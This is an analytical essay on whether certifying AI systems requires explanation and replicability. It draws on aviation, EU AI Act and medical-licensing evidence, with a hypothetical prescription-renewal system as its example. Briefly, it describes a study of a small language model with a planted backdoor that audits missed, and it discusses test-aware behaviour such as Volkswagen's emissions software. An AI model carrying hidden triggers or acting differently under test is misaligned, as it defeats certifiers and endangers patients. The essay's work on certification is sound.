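# Licensing and certifying AI systems: whether explanation and replicability are needed, and what other evidence there is

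## What a licence or certificate says, and why explanation and replicability are asked for

A licence is permission from an authority to do something that the law would otherwise forbid. A certificate is a certifying body's written statement that a person, product or process meets stated criteria. Both exist for people who cannot do the checking themselves, such as a surgeon's patients or an airline's passengers. AI systems now do some of the work that has long required a licence or certificate, and regulators have to decide what evidence would justify granting them one. Some people hold that no AI system can qualify unless its makers can explain how it works and reproduce what it does, although doctors and pilots hold licences without meeting either condition.

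The words "licence" and "certification" overlap in everyday use. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Frequently asked questions about data on certifications and licenses*, distinguishes workers' credentials by who issues them. A government agency issues a licence, which gives legal authority to work in an occupation. A non-governmental body awards a certification based on an examination, and the certification does not give that authority. Both expire unless the holder renews them. Some states call teachers' credentials certifications, but the Bureau counts them as licences because a state issues them and teachers legally need them.

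A better test is legal effect. The National Registry's *Legal Differences Between Certification and Licensure* applies this test to American ambulance crews, whom the Registry, a private body, certifies and the states license. If the law defines a scope of practice (the tasks, patients and degree of independence that a licence allows) and only people with state authorisation may work within it, those people hold licences, whatever the state calls the document. An American pilot's "certificate" is therefore a licence, and an AI certificate would be one too if the law forbade release without it. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, describes AI licensing as mandatory certification before release.

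### Who vouches, and for what

Conformity assessment means checking a product or process against legal or technical requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary published by the two main international standards bodies, names the result according to who vouches for it. A provider that vouches for its own product issues a declaration. Certification comes from a third party that is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the product. In accreditation, an accreditation body attests that the certifier itself is competent and impartial. According to a note in the standard, none of these statements is by itself a legal guarantee.

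Aviation shows that an authority can approve several different things. OpenJurist's text of *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design organization certificates*, a section of US law, describes three documents that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues. The type certificate covers a design. The production certificate allows a manufacturer to build duplicates of that design. The airworthiness certificate covers one aircraft, which must conform to the approved design and, after inspection, be in condition for safe operation. A manufacturer that knowingly presents an aircraft that departs from the design risks a penalty of up to $1 million per aircraft. According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, the agency audits a manufacturer's quality system before granting a production certificate, and the holder can then obtain airworthiness certificates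 "without further showing". When it issues those airworthiness certificates, the FAA is therefore relying partly on how the factory works.

| What the approval covers | Example | Issuer | What the issuer vouches for | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Medical licence | Government licensing agency | The holder met set criteria and may practise within a stated scope | It lapses without renewal, or the agency revokes it |
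| A product type | Type certificate | FAA | The design performs properly and meets minimum standards | The FAA amends, suspends or revokes it |
| A single item | Airworthiness certificate | FAA | This aircraft matches the design and is safe to operate | The FAA suspends or revokes it |
| A management system | Quality-management certificate | Certification body, ideally accredited | The organisation follows specified procedures | The body suspends or withdraws it |

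A management-system certificate concerns how an organisation runs its work, and a well-run organisation can still ship a bad product. The European Union's AI Act addresses this in *Annex VII* (European Commission), under which a notified body (an assessor that a member state has designated) examines both the provider's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation. The notified body then keeps the quality management system under surveillance.

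Certificates under the Act last at most five years for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, and at most four years for the Act's own list of high-risk uses, according to the European Commission's *Article 44*. If a notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider corrects the fault in time. The body must give reasons, and the provider can appeal. Only part of the Act applies so far, and it takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025).

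A certificate may also stop covering a system that changes. The European Commission's *Recital 128* treats a system as new, and in need of a new assessment, when its intended purpose changes or when a change such as a different software architecture may affect compliance. The Commission's *Article 43* lets systems keep learning in use without a new assessment, provided that the provider set the permitted changes in advance, at the first assessment. Rules that decide which modifications need new evidence or approval are called change control. No similar rule applies to doctors, who may treat patients differently after reading a journal and keep the same licence. An AI system that does a doctor's work is hard to place, because it does a person's job but changes as a product does.

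Another option is to license the people who use AI, which *The AI Driver's Licence* proposes for advanced systems. That would not remove the need for evidence about the AI system itself. Blasch, Bin and Liu (2021) observe in *Certifiable Artificial Intelligence Through Data Fusion* that a driving test assumes someone has already certified the car.

### An example: renewing prescriptions

Suppose a company builds a system that renews prescriptions. Pilot programs in Utah have tried real systems of this kind. A patient who has taken the same medicine for some time asks for another three months' supply. The system reads the medical record, asks about symptoms and side effects, and then renews the prescription or refers the patient to a clinician. It may not start a new drug or change a dose. It handles only adults whose records it can read, and only medicines on a fixed list. These limits make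 up its operating domain, the stated conditions under which its makers intend it to work and for which a certifier would vouch.

All four rows of the table could apply to the system. Prescribing is a restricted act, so somebody has to permit it, much as a medical board licenses a doctor. A certifier could approve version 3 of the system as a type, and separately approve the installation at one clinic, where the link to the records might drop a field that was present in testing. It could also approve the company's procedures for building and updating the software.

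One written requirement might be that the system never renews a lithium prescription without a blood test from the past six months. Lithium is a psychiatric drug whose toxic level is close to its effective one, so a wrong renewal could seriously harm the patient.

### Explanation, interpretation and traceability

An explanation, in the strict sense, is a true causal account of how the system itself gets from an input to an output. Landgrebe (2022), in *Certifiable AI*, takes this sense from the philosophy of science and uses Maxwell's equations as the model example, because they describe almost exactly how electromagnetic fields behave with only a few variables and constants. He argues that nobody can explain a large neural network this way, because its millions or billions of interacting terms cannot be reduced to a causal model that a person could follow.

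An interpretation is a simplified description that helps people make sense of a system but may not match how it actually works. One example is a heatmap that colours the parts of an image that counted most towards its classification. Landgrebe would judge an interpretation by whether people of similar background understand it the same way. This tests whether readers agree, but they can all agree on a description that is false of the system.

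The distinction matters for the lithium rule. Suppose the system refers a patient to a clinician, highlights the empty field for the blood test, and adds the sentence "no recent lithium level". A doctor would find that reassuring, but the highlight and the sentence could look the same if the system had learned to refer every lithium patient over 60. An explanation would show whether the system referred the patient because the test was missing or because the patient was over 60 and taking lithium.

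*When to Trust AI* (2023), a survey of certification methods for neural networks, notes that authors often use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably. It adds that interpretability usually means explaining how the model works, which is close to what Landgrebe calls explanation. When a system is claimed to be "explainable", it is worth asking which of the two the developer can supply.

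Traceability is a recorded link from each requirement to the code, data and tests that satisfy it. For the lithium rule, the record would link the written requirement to the software that fetches the test date, the training examples that involve lithium, and the test cases with missing, old and recent results. An inspector could check these links without understanding how the network computes its answer. The network could still get the seventh-month case wrong even if the record were complete.

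### Three meanings of "replicable"

People who ask for replicability may want any of three properties, and a system can have one without the others.

- Repeatability: the same system gives the same output when it gets the same input again. A tester submits one patient's file a hundred times and counts how often the decision changes.
- Exact copy: a second instance has the same parameters, code and settings as the first. The clinic's technicians compare the installed files and settings with the ones that the certifier tested.
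- Retraining reproducibility: running the training again yields the same model, or at least one that meets the same performance requirements. The company trains version 3 from scratch a second time and puts the result through the same tests.

A system that picks its words partly at random may give different answers to the same input, even though every clinic runs a perfect copy of it. A system that always gives the same answer may be impossible to retrain, for instance because the company has deleted some of the data. An aircraft production certificate covers something similar to perfect copying, the manufacture of duplicates of an approved design, although two aircraft are never identical in the way that two files can be.

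### The argument in steps

The case for requiring both explanation and replicability runs as follows.

1. To certify a system for a stated use is to predict that it will behave acceptably in cases it has not yet met.
2. Tests cover a finite number of cases, and usually a tiny share of those that could arise.
3. Passing the tests therefore does not, on its own, justify the prediction about the remaining cases.
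4. Only an explanation justifies it, because only a causal account shows why the behaviour should carry over from the tested cases to the untested ones.
5. The prediction concerns the system that the certifier examined, and only a reproducible system remains that system.
6. So nobody should certify or license a system that its makers cannot explain and reproduce.

Step 1 is mostly right, but it is imprecise about what the certifier predicts. Strictly, the issuer attests that someone has demonstrated that the product meets the requirements. ISO/IEC distinguish verification, which can confirm claims about results already obtained, from validation, which can confirm that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. A patient cares about validation. But the predictions "this system will never renew lithium without a test" and "this system makes a harmful renewal less than once in 100,000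 requests" require very different evidence.

Step 2 is hard to dispute. If a medical record held only 40 yes-or-no facts, there would be about 1.1 trillion possible records (2 to the power of 40), and real records hold far more. The inference to step 3 is weaker than it looks. If testers draw their cases at random from the operating domain, they can use the results to estimate how often the system will fail on other cases from that domain, but not to predict which patient it will fail. Whether a certifier can accept that depends on the failure rate and the harm. The estimate also stops being valid if next year's patients differ from the sample.

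Most of the disagreement is about step 4. Landgrebe thinks that neural networks cannot be explained, but he rejects the step because authorities certify aircraft by specification and testing even though engineers cannot model exactly how lift works. But engineers do have an approximate theory of lift, so the comparison shows only that certifiers can manage without an exact explanation, not that they can manage without any. His own design for certifiable AI also ends with an explicit stage. Learned components feed into fixed logical rules, which testers can check against the specification. In the prescription system, these rules would block any lithium renewal without a recent test, provided the learned components had read the test date correctly.

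*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026), by contrast, defends something close to step 4, but reports a result that complicates it. The experiment used a small language model with a planted backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches the model's behaviour. On ordinary data without the trigger, neither the check on predictions nor the audit of explanations detected the backdoor, even when the attack succeeded almost every time in use. The "explanations" were scores for how much each piece of text contributed to the output, which makes them interpretations in the sense used here. The experiment therefore does not show whether a true causal account would have exposed the trigger.

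Step 5 depends on which meaning of replicability its defenders have in mind. If every clinic runs an exact copy of the files that the certifier tested, then every clinic has the system that was tested, and it is not obvious why anyone would also need to train it again. Random variation in the output is a nuisance, but testers can measure it. Systems that keep learning are the difficult case, and *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) lists continuous learning, opacity and dependence on data as obstacles to certification. The EU's rule on changes fixed in advance is an attempt to certify such systems without requiring them to stop changing.

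Step 6 follows only if steps 3, 4 and 5 all hold in their strong form. Someone who rejects step 4 still owes an account of what else could support the prediction. For the prescription system, a certifier could ask for any of these:

- An examination, in which the system works through invented patient files and clinicians mark its decisions against an agreed key.
- Failure statistics: the number of harmful renewals in a large random sample of real requests, with an upper limit on the failure probability (the chance of a defined failure per use).
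- A formal verification, meaning a mathematical proof that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set. For example, no combination of field values gets a lithium renewal past the final rule when the test date is missing.
- A run-time monitor, a separate and simpler program that checks each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy and blocks the unsafe ones.
- Development records that show where the training data came from, who reviewed the lithium cases, and what the company did about each failed test. Confidence of this sort, drawn from how a product came about, is called process assurance.
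- An independent audit, with outsiders free to choose their own test files and to interview the staff.
- Supervised use, in which a doctor countersigns every renewal for the first few months, and the certifier relaxes the rule medicine by medicine as the record of agreement grows.

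## What licensing bodies know about human professionals

Medical boards already use several items on that list. They examine candidates, check where they trained, have them work under supervision and keep records on them afterwards. They don't ask for a causal explanation of how a candidate's brain works, and they can't replicate the candidate. So it matters how good their evidence is and how much of it depends on the candidate being human.

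### What goes into the file

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) describes the American requirements for a medical licence in *About Physician Licensure*. A candidate must have a medical degree, pass a national examination in several parts, and complete at least one year of residency, the supervised work that follows medical school. Some states require two or three years of residency, and many boards limit how often a candidate may retake the examination. Residents usually practise on a permit valid only inside their training programme. Before granting a full licence, the board's staff verify the degree and the training, search a database of disciplinary actions, and review the candidate's answers about health, malpractice settlements and convictions.

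The resulting medical licence covers "the general, undifferentiated practice of medicine", so the board does not stop a psychiatrist from operating on a knee. Hospitals set that limit by deciding which procedures each doctor may perform there. Aviation licensing is much narrower, requiring an airline captain to hold a separate rating for each type of jet.

| Evidence | American doctor | American airline captain |
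|---|---|---|
| Training | Medical degree | Usually 1,500 hours of flying |
| Examination | National examination in several parts | Written test, then a practical test with an examiner |
| Supervised practice | At least one year of residency | Flights with instructors, then a period as captain under a senior pilot's eye |
| Scope | All of medicine, which hospitals then narrow | Named types of aircraft |
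| Periodic checks | Renewal every one or two years, usually with proof of further education | Regular simulator or flight checks, and a medical examination every six months from age 40 |
| Complaints and discipline | The board can warn, restrict, suspend or revoke | The FAA can suspend or revoke |

Pilots have to demonstrate their skill repeatedly, while doctors renew a licence mostly by submitting paperwork. Specialty boards do ask doctors to recertify, but *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* (Buscemi, Wang and colleagues, 2013), a review of the research, found no strong evidence that certified or recertified internists have healthier patients.

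### Do the examinations predict practice?

Canada added a clinical skills test to its licensing requirements in the early 1990s. Each candidate saw 20 cases played by actors, mostly for five or ten minutes each, while a doctor watched and scored. *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007) followed 3,424 doctors who took the test between 1993 and 1996 and then practised in Ontario or Quebec, and counted the complaints against them that the provincial regulators upheld after investigation, up to 2005.

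Doctors who had communicated badly with the actors received more complaints from real patients. Doctors whose communication scores were two standard deviations lower had a 38% higher rate of upheld complaints (95% confidence interval 18% to 61%). The bottom quarter had 4.26 upheld complaints per 100 years of practice, and the top quarter had 2.51.

That difference between groups is real, but it is a poor guide to individual doctors. The 853 doctors in the bottom quarter had 236 upheld complaints between them, so at least 617 had none. A board that refused all 853 a licence would have turned away a large majority with no upheld complaints.

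Two other scores from the same test, for gathering information and for solving the clinical problem, did not predict complaints, although both look closer to the substance of medicine. A better predictor was the part of the older written examination that asked only about the critical decisions in each case, where doctors tend to make mistakes and a mistake harms the patient. A score two standard deviations lower on that part was associated with 77% more upheld complaints about quality of care, though the interval is wide (25% to 156%). Tamblyn and colleagues suspect that the choice of questions explains the result.

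The communication score was also very noisy, because only three or four of the 20 cases tested communication. Its internal consistency ranged from 0.25 to 0.50, where 1 would be perfect. The researchers think this noise made the link with complaints look weaker than it is. They estimate that a fair pass-or-fail decision on communication would take 10 to 14 cases.

Complaints are an imperfect measure of harm, because patients notice rudeness more easily than a missed diagnosis. Norcini, Boulet and colleagues (2014) studied deaths instead, in *The Relationship Between Licensing Examination Performance and the Outcomes of Care*. They compared mortality with the attending doctor's score on the clinical-knowledge part of the US licensing examination, using 60,958 Pennsylvania hospital stays for heart attack or heart failure. All the doctors had graduated abroad. Each extra point was associated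 with 0.2% lower mortality, or about 4% for one standard deviation.

This does not prove that the doctors' knowledge saved the patients. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* (2018) found a similar association between British postgraduate examination results and later discipline. It points out that Norcini and colleagues imply a causal link without discussing one directly. High scorers may, for example, get jobs in better hospitals.

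Two later studies address that possibility in different ways. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) used a statistical model that separates the doctor's contribution from the hospital's. It covered 150,907 patients, 1,744 doctors and 170 hospitals. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds of death (interval 1% to 11%). Since 2.7% of the patients died, that means one or two fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. Differences between doctors accounted for only about 5% of the variation in mortality, compared with 12% for differences between hospitals. The study came from the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the examination and has an interest in the result.

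In *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) compared doctors within the same hospital. They followed 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors through 455,120 stays by older patients. They used scores from the specialty certification exam, which doctors don't need to pass to get a licence. Patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than patients of those in the bottom quarter, or about three fewer deaths per 1,000 stays. At 30 days the difference was 3.5%.

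The same study gives reason to doubt that supervision is more reliable than tests. At the end of residency, supervisors rate each doctor on a national scale after watching them work for years. Those ratings had no detectable relation to patient mortality or readmission. Patients of highly rated doctors had an estimated 2.7% more deaths than patients of doctors with low ratings, with an interval from 5.2% fewer to 10.6% more.

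Supervisors' ratings do predict other outcomes, including patients' complaints and survey answers. *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice* (Han, Hamstra and colleagues, 2023) followed 9,340 doctors and found that those whose supervisors had rated them lower for professionalism and communication received more complaints in their first year of practice. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* (Chen, Mylod and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of patients giving the most favourable answer was 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points higher for better-rated doctors, depending on the question. The study covered only 1,349 of some 51,000 trainees, mainly because most of the others went to work in places that did not use the same survey company.

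So doctors' scores on knowledge tests seem to be related to patient deaths, while supervisors' opinions of a doctor's manner are related to patient complaints. I would not expect either kind of evidence to replace the other, and the same caution applies to a certifier who has only one kind of evidence about an AI system.

People who never pass a licensing examination do not normally get to practise, so researchers can rarely see how their patients would have fared. The Canadian study is a partial exception, because 52 of its 3,424 doctors never passed the clinical skills test but got a licence while the new requirement was coming in. The data mostly show that higher scores go with better outcomes among people who passed, not that the pass mark is in the right place. Abulela and colleagues argue, plausibly, that leaving out the lowest scorers probably makes the examination look less predictive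 than it is. Even with a full record of past complaints, picking out dangerous practitioners early is "notoriously difficult", according to *Identification of practitioners at high risk of complaints to health profession regulators* (Spittal, Bismark and Studdert, 2019), a study of 715,415 Australians in 14 health professions.

### Does licensing itself raise quality?

An examination can predict good practice even if a licence based on it does not help patients. Hospitals might have screened out the weak candidates anyway, or the licence might leave patients with too few doctors.

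The best evidence for licensing comes from early twentieth-century American medicine, when standards were low and many weak medical schools closed. In *Medical School Closures, Market Adjustment, and Mortality in the Flexner Report Era*, Clay, Miller and colleagues (2025) compared counties by how heavily they had depended on the closing schools. The closures cut the number of doctors per head by 4%, yet infant mortality fell by 8% and other mortality by 4%, apparently because there were fewer badly trained doctors. This is evidence for training standards more than for licences, though the two usually come together.

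Many foreign doctors arrived in Chile in the 2010s, and the share of candidates who passed the licensing examination fell from 92% to 58%. *Physicians' Occupational Licensing and the Quantity-Quality Trade-Off* (Atal, Larroucau and colleagues, 2025) used the influx to separate the effect of having more doctors from the effect of having better ones. A fall of one standard deviation in doctors' average quality, measured through examination scores, raised hospital deaths by 21%. Having 1% fewer doctors raised deaths by 0.55%.

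Raising the pass mark improves the average quality of doctors but reduces their number, and these changes have opposite effects on mortality. By their estimates, a hospital that loses 10% of its doctors needs average quality to rise by 0.26 standard deviations to keep mortality level. A stricter pass mark that removed 10% of the doctors would raise quality by about 0.32 standard deviations, so mortality would fall slightly, but the hospital would also treat fewer patients. The effect also fades as people resit the exam. More than 80% of those who failed their first attempt in 2013 had passed by 2018.

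The evidence is much weaker outside medicine. The Institute for Justice, an American advocacy group that campaigns against licensing rules, lists 29 studies of licensing and quality in *Appendix C: Relevant Prior Literature*. Five found that licensing improved quality, three found that it made quality worse, twelve found no effect and nine had mixed results. The tally alone is weak evidence, because the group opposes licensing and the list combines occupations as different as florists and dentists. Still, even the two studies of doctors were classed as one "mixed" and one "no effect". The only study of airline pilots measured flight delays, which are not the main reason for licensing pilots.

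*Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers* (Hall, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent improvement from licensing, either in passengers' ratings or in measurements of how people drove. It compared licensed and unlicensed drivers across the border between New York City and New Jersey, and in Houston before and after the city dropped its requirement. The comparison is unusually clean because Uber's app tends to send the nearest driver, so passengers get a licensed or an unlicensed one almost at random. But the "unlicensed" drivers still had ordinary driving licences and lacked the extra permit to carry paying passengers, and Uber was collecting ratings on all of them.

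I think licensing helps most where the unlicensed alternative is really bad and the customer cannot tell. Even then, stricter requirements may lower average quality. Sauer and Kugler reached this conclusion in *Doctors Without Borders?*, a study of immigrant doctors who had to requalify, because the better candidates do not always go through with it. The prescription system should be compared with what clinics would install if no certifier existed, and with patients running out of medicine while they wait for an appointment.

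### Why 20 cases can be enough for a person

The Canadian test had only 20 cases, as many patients as a family doctor may see in a day. That is a strangely small sample to support a licence to treat anyone for decades, but three things about people help compensate for its size.

People have similar minds and a broadly similar upbringing, so licensing examiners leave out most of what a doctor has to be able to do. They never check whether a candidate would notice that a man asking for a refill is drunk, or knows that a patient who has died no longer needs medication. Any candidate who reaches the examination can do these things, so the examiners can ask about the things on which candidates differ.

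I think this common floor matters more than any general talent for medicine. In the Canadian data, communication scores and written scores correlated at only 0.14, or 0.23 after a correction for noise, so the board could infer little about how a doctor would do on one part from a good score on the other.

Where doctors trained seems to matter less than one might expect, at least once they have met the same requirements. The Hospitalist reported a study of 1.2 million American hospital admissions in which Yusuke Tsugawa and his colleagues found 30-day mortality of 11.2% among patients of doctors trained abroad and 11.6% among patients of doctors trained in the United States. Both groups of doctors had passed the national examination and done a residency. Norcini and colleagues studied only doctors who had graduated abroad, and found that their examination scores still predicted patient mortality.

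A certifier can't take such a floor for granted in an AI system. A system that learned from human writing will share much of what people know, but the certifier has to test how much. The prescription system might answer hard questions about drug interactions and still renew a prescription for a patient whose record shows that they have died. The certifier would have to list the things that nobody bothers to ask a doctor and test those as well, or narrow the operating domain until the list is short. An AI system is easier to certify in one respect, because two exact copies are far more alike than two doctors are, and a test of one is also evidence about the other.

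People also make familiar kinds of mistakes. The most predictive Canadian questions were possible because the people who wrote them already knew which mistakes doctors tend to make. Regulators in Quebec sort complaints into 55 categories and those in Ontario into 57, and 82% of the upheld complaints were about either communication or quality of care. Mistakes are also concentrated among particular people. *Risk identification and prediction of complaints and misconduct against health practitioners* (2023), a review of the field, reports that a small share of practitioners can account for up to half of all claims, so a regulator can do a lot of good by identifying them.

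An AI system's errors may well cluster too, but the certifier has to discover where, and an update may move them. A blind spot in one version is also present in every clinic that runs it, so it can harm more patients than one doctor's blind spot would. Failure records from testing and use could gradually take the place of examiners' familiarity with human error. Until those records exist, an AI examination that borrows its questions from the doctors' examination will test for mistakes that doctors make, which may not be the ones the system makes.

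Finally, a board can question professionals and punish them. In Ontario and Quebec, investigators read the patient's letter, the doctor's reply and the medical records, and interview witnesses if necessary. They settle most cases with advice or a warning, but the most serious go to a formal hearing, which can end in the loss of the licence. An examination shows what candidates can do when they are trying hard, and the threat of discipline gives them a reason to keep trying years later, when nobody is watching them work.

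It is hard to say how much this threat contributes. Of the 696 upheld complaints in the Canadian study, 71 led to a recommendation of counselling, training or discipline, and the rest ended in warnings. None led to immediate loss of a licence. Sanctions may be rare because they deter so well, but the figures would look the same if they were rare for other reasons.

This support carries over to AI better than the other two, provided that the penalties fall on the company. A regulator can withdraw every copy of a system at once, which it cannot do with a bad habit that thousands of doctors share. Fines and lawsuits can make managers careful about what they release, but they cannot make the system itself take more care over the last renewal of a long day. They therefore have their effect during development and maintenance, before a patient makes a request.

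### But doctors can explain themselves

Defenders of explanation can reply that licensing boards do rely on it, and get it from the candidates themselves. A doctor who refused to renew a lithium prescription, for example, will explain why if asked.

Licensing bodies rely on candidates' explanations less than one would think when they grant a licence. The Canadian written examination had about 450 multiple-choice questions, which record only the answer, not how the candidate reached it. A professional's reasons become important later, when someone complains.

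People's explanations of their own decisions are also less accurate than they feel. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when the experimenters asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often work out a plausible reason for what they did, much as an onlooker would, and sincerely believe they are remembering it.

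In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes they used a conjuring trick to hand the person the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. In the other cases they gave reasons for a choice they had not made, and some cited features that only the rejected face had.

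Professionals train for years to make their judgments, so they may have better access to their reasons than shoppers choosing stockings do. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can report fairly well what they are attending to while they work through a problem, but are less reliable when asked afterwards why they did it, as they always are in a complaints investigation.

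A doctor's account of her decision is therefore often an interpretation, in the sense used earlier. It may match what happened in her head, but neither she nor the board can be sure. Boards still have good reason to want the account, because they can check the facts and reasoning in it. If she says she refused the lithium because the last blood test was eight months old, an investigator can look up the date of the test and ask other doctors whether that is a sound reason to refuse. If the date is right and the reason is sound, the decision was defensible, even if she actually refused because of a vague dislike of the patient.

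An AI system could give reasons for the same purpose, and an investigator could check them in the same way. But the doctor's reasons also give some assurance about her future decisions. Once she has told the board that she won't prescribe lithium without a recent test, she knows her colleagues will expect her to follow that rule, and she will probably try. If the prescription system produced the same rule, a certifier would have to run a few hundred more lithium cases to find out whether the system follows it.

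## Arguments and experiments on explanation

Testing the prescription system on a few hundred lithium cases would show how it handles cases of that kind. Writers on certification disagree about whether such results can ever be enough to certify a system, or whether someone must also know why it behaves as it does. They also disagree about whether anyone could find that out.

### Can anyone explain a large network?

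Landgrebe thinks no one can explain a large network, because it has too many interacting terms to follow. He divides the methods of "explainable AI" into local and global ones. Local methods approximate the network near one input with a simple formula that adds up a score for each feature. The approximation gets worse quickly as the input changes. Global methods look for patterns across many inputs, for instance by labelling a unit inside the network "water or river, but not blue". He thinks neither kind helps anyone predict what the network will do with the next input.

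One of his own examples suggests that interpretations are worth more than this. Heatmaps from an image classifier indicated, but did not prove, that it recognised horses by a note printed on the photographs. Researchers confirmed this by moving the notes onto pictures of cars, which the network then classified as horses. They did not understand the rest of the network, but this one causal fact would be enough for a certifier to refuse a certificate.

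Some small networks have full explanations. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a tiny network adds numbers that wrap around, as on a clock with 113 hours. The network converts the numbers into waves and combines them with trigonometric identities. The researchers checked this account by removing parts of the network and seeing whether its performance changed as predicted.

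Results for large models are much patchier. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced chains of internal features in a commercial language model. They got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then into only part of the computation. So Landgrebe is roughly right about what anyone can do with large networks today, but he has not shown that explaining them is impossible.

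Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) belong to a working group from Airbus, Renault, Thales and other companies. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, they note that a sufficiently complete causal model of a network could replace the network. Engineers mostly use networks for tasks where nobody has such a model, so a rule requiring a full explanation before certification would come close to banning neural networks for those tasks. Some people may want that, but they should then defend the rule as a ban.

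### What should the certifier look at?

Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, describe a certification procedure that the inspection company TÜV Austria developed with the university in Linz. They call a neural network a white box because its developers can read every number inside it and repeat every calculation, though no human could take in the whole. They want certifiers to have the same access. Auditors examine the data and the algorithms that produced the trained network, but don't have to interpret the network itself. Winter and colleagues think it is a mistake to require a system to produce arguments for its decisions until someone can ensure that those arguments match the real causes. In their view, people's own arguments seldom do.

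They argue that certifiers need access because a certifier who saw only inputs and outputs would have to try every possible input. But their own procedure does not prove the network correct either, and it depends heavily on a representative set of test cases, which an outsider could also run. A better reason for access is that an auditor who can see the training data can check that the test cases were not in it. Without that check, a high score might only mean that the system had memorised the answers.

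The procedure also does not cover the prescription system. It covers supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) in low-risk uses. Winter and colleagues propose a four-level scale and place systems that could kill someone at level 3 or 4, but their procedure only goes up to level 2.

Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, reject explanation as a requirement for certifying a more dangerous machine, an aircraft that lands itself using a camera. "We choose not to open the AI black box," they write. They argue that there are too many network designs, changing too fast, for certifiers to study each one, and that allowing only interpretable designs would reduce performance and therefore safety. They accept that explanations can help developers find bugs and help investigators after an accident, but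 consider them "unnecessary for the certification argument", which rests on the probability of failure across the operating domain. Two of the three worked for Xwing, a company developing autonomous aircraft, so they had an interest in a certification route open to its product.

Their position is plausible because of the conditions they attach to it. The network stops learning before it enters service, and the developer lists the operating conditions and how often each should occur. The network does not fly the aircraft, and conventional software limits and monitors its output. In their illustration, it may therefore miss a runway once in 10,000 approaches, although some other functions must not fail more than once in a billion. They also note that the European aviation regulator does not accept an estimate of failure probability on its own. All this supports treating one small component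 of a well-understood system as a black box, but a general-purpose assistant that writes and runs its own programs would meet few of these conditions.

Delseny and colleagues consider what explanations different people need. A pilot who has to take over in an emergency needs to know what the system could not handle and what to do next, and an account of its internal logic might waste time. A doctor reviewing a machine's diagnosis needs to know why it chose that diagnosis over the others, and the group calls explanations "definitively required" in this case. Explanations could also give a certifying authority more confidence, but the group knew of no established way to show that an explanation of a network was correct. They list how far certification needs explanations as an open problem.

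Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, are more confident, and want certifiers to move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding". They compare explanation to a structural inspection. The inspector would check whether the features a network relies on fit known physics, such as conservation laws, and whether its explanations stay stable under unusual conditions. Inconsistent explanations would be treated as a sign of uncertainty. They argue that a network that uses the right mechanism is more likely to cope with conditions that nobody tested.

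Vinuesa and colleagues propose this but report no trial in which such inspections led to better certification decisions. Their examples come largely from fluid mechanics, where explanations can be checked against physical laws. Prescribing allows fewer such checks. Pharmacology explains why a lithium patient's kidneys matter, but no law determines which vague complaint should send a patient to a doctor. Vinuesa and colleagues also warn that an explanation can be illusory and needs its own validation.

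### When finite tests are enough

Certifiers can test only finitely many cases, but if they can sample those cases at random from the operating domain, they can estimate a system's failure rate without an explanation of how it works. Suppose the prescription system makes a harmful renewal once in every 1,000 requests. The chance that 3,000 randomly chosen requests would all go well is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%, so 3,000 good results are fairly strong evidence that the true rate is lower. The number of possible patient records does not affect this calculation, which is also why pollsters can estimate a country's opinions from a thousand people, without knowing why anyone holds them.

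The calculation assumes that next year's requests will resemble this year's, that failures are common enough to appear in a sample, and that the system will behave the same way in use as in the test. If any of these assumptions is false, more tests of the same kind may not help, but a true explanation might.

Conditions often change. A clinic might install new record software that fills in the lithium test date when a doctor orders the test, even if the patient never gives blood. Last year's requests contain no such records, so no sample of them would reveal the problem. Someone who knew that the system checked only for a date, not a result, could predict the failure before it hurt anyone.

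Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing because it takes so many cases. To show with the same confidence that fatal renewals happen less than once in 10 million requests, a certifier would need about 30 million randomly chosen requests with no fatal renewals. A certifier who knew how the system combines drug doses and kidney results might find the dangerous combination much sooner.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that behaved differently when tested. Their software recognised an official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed this. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem with a better test, measuring emissions on the road. Engineers could then find the rule in the software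 because somebody had written it. If a network learned such a rule, no line of code would contain it. In the backdoor experiment described earlier, scores for the importance of each piece of text did not reveal the trigger either.

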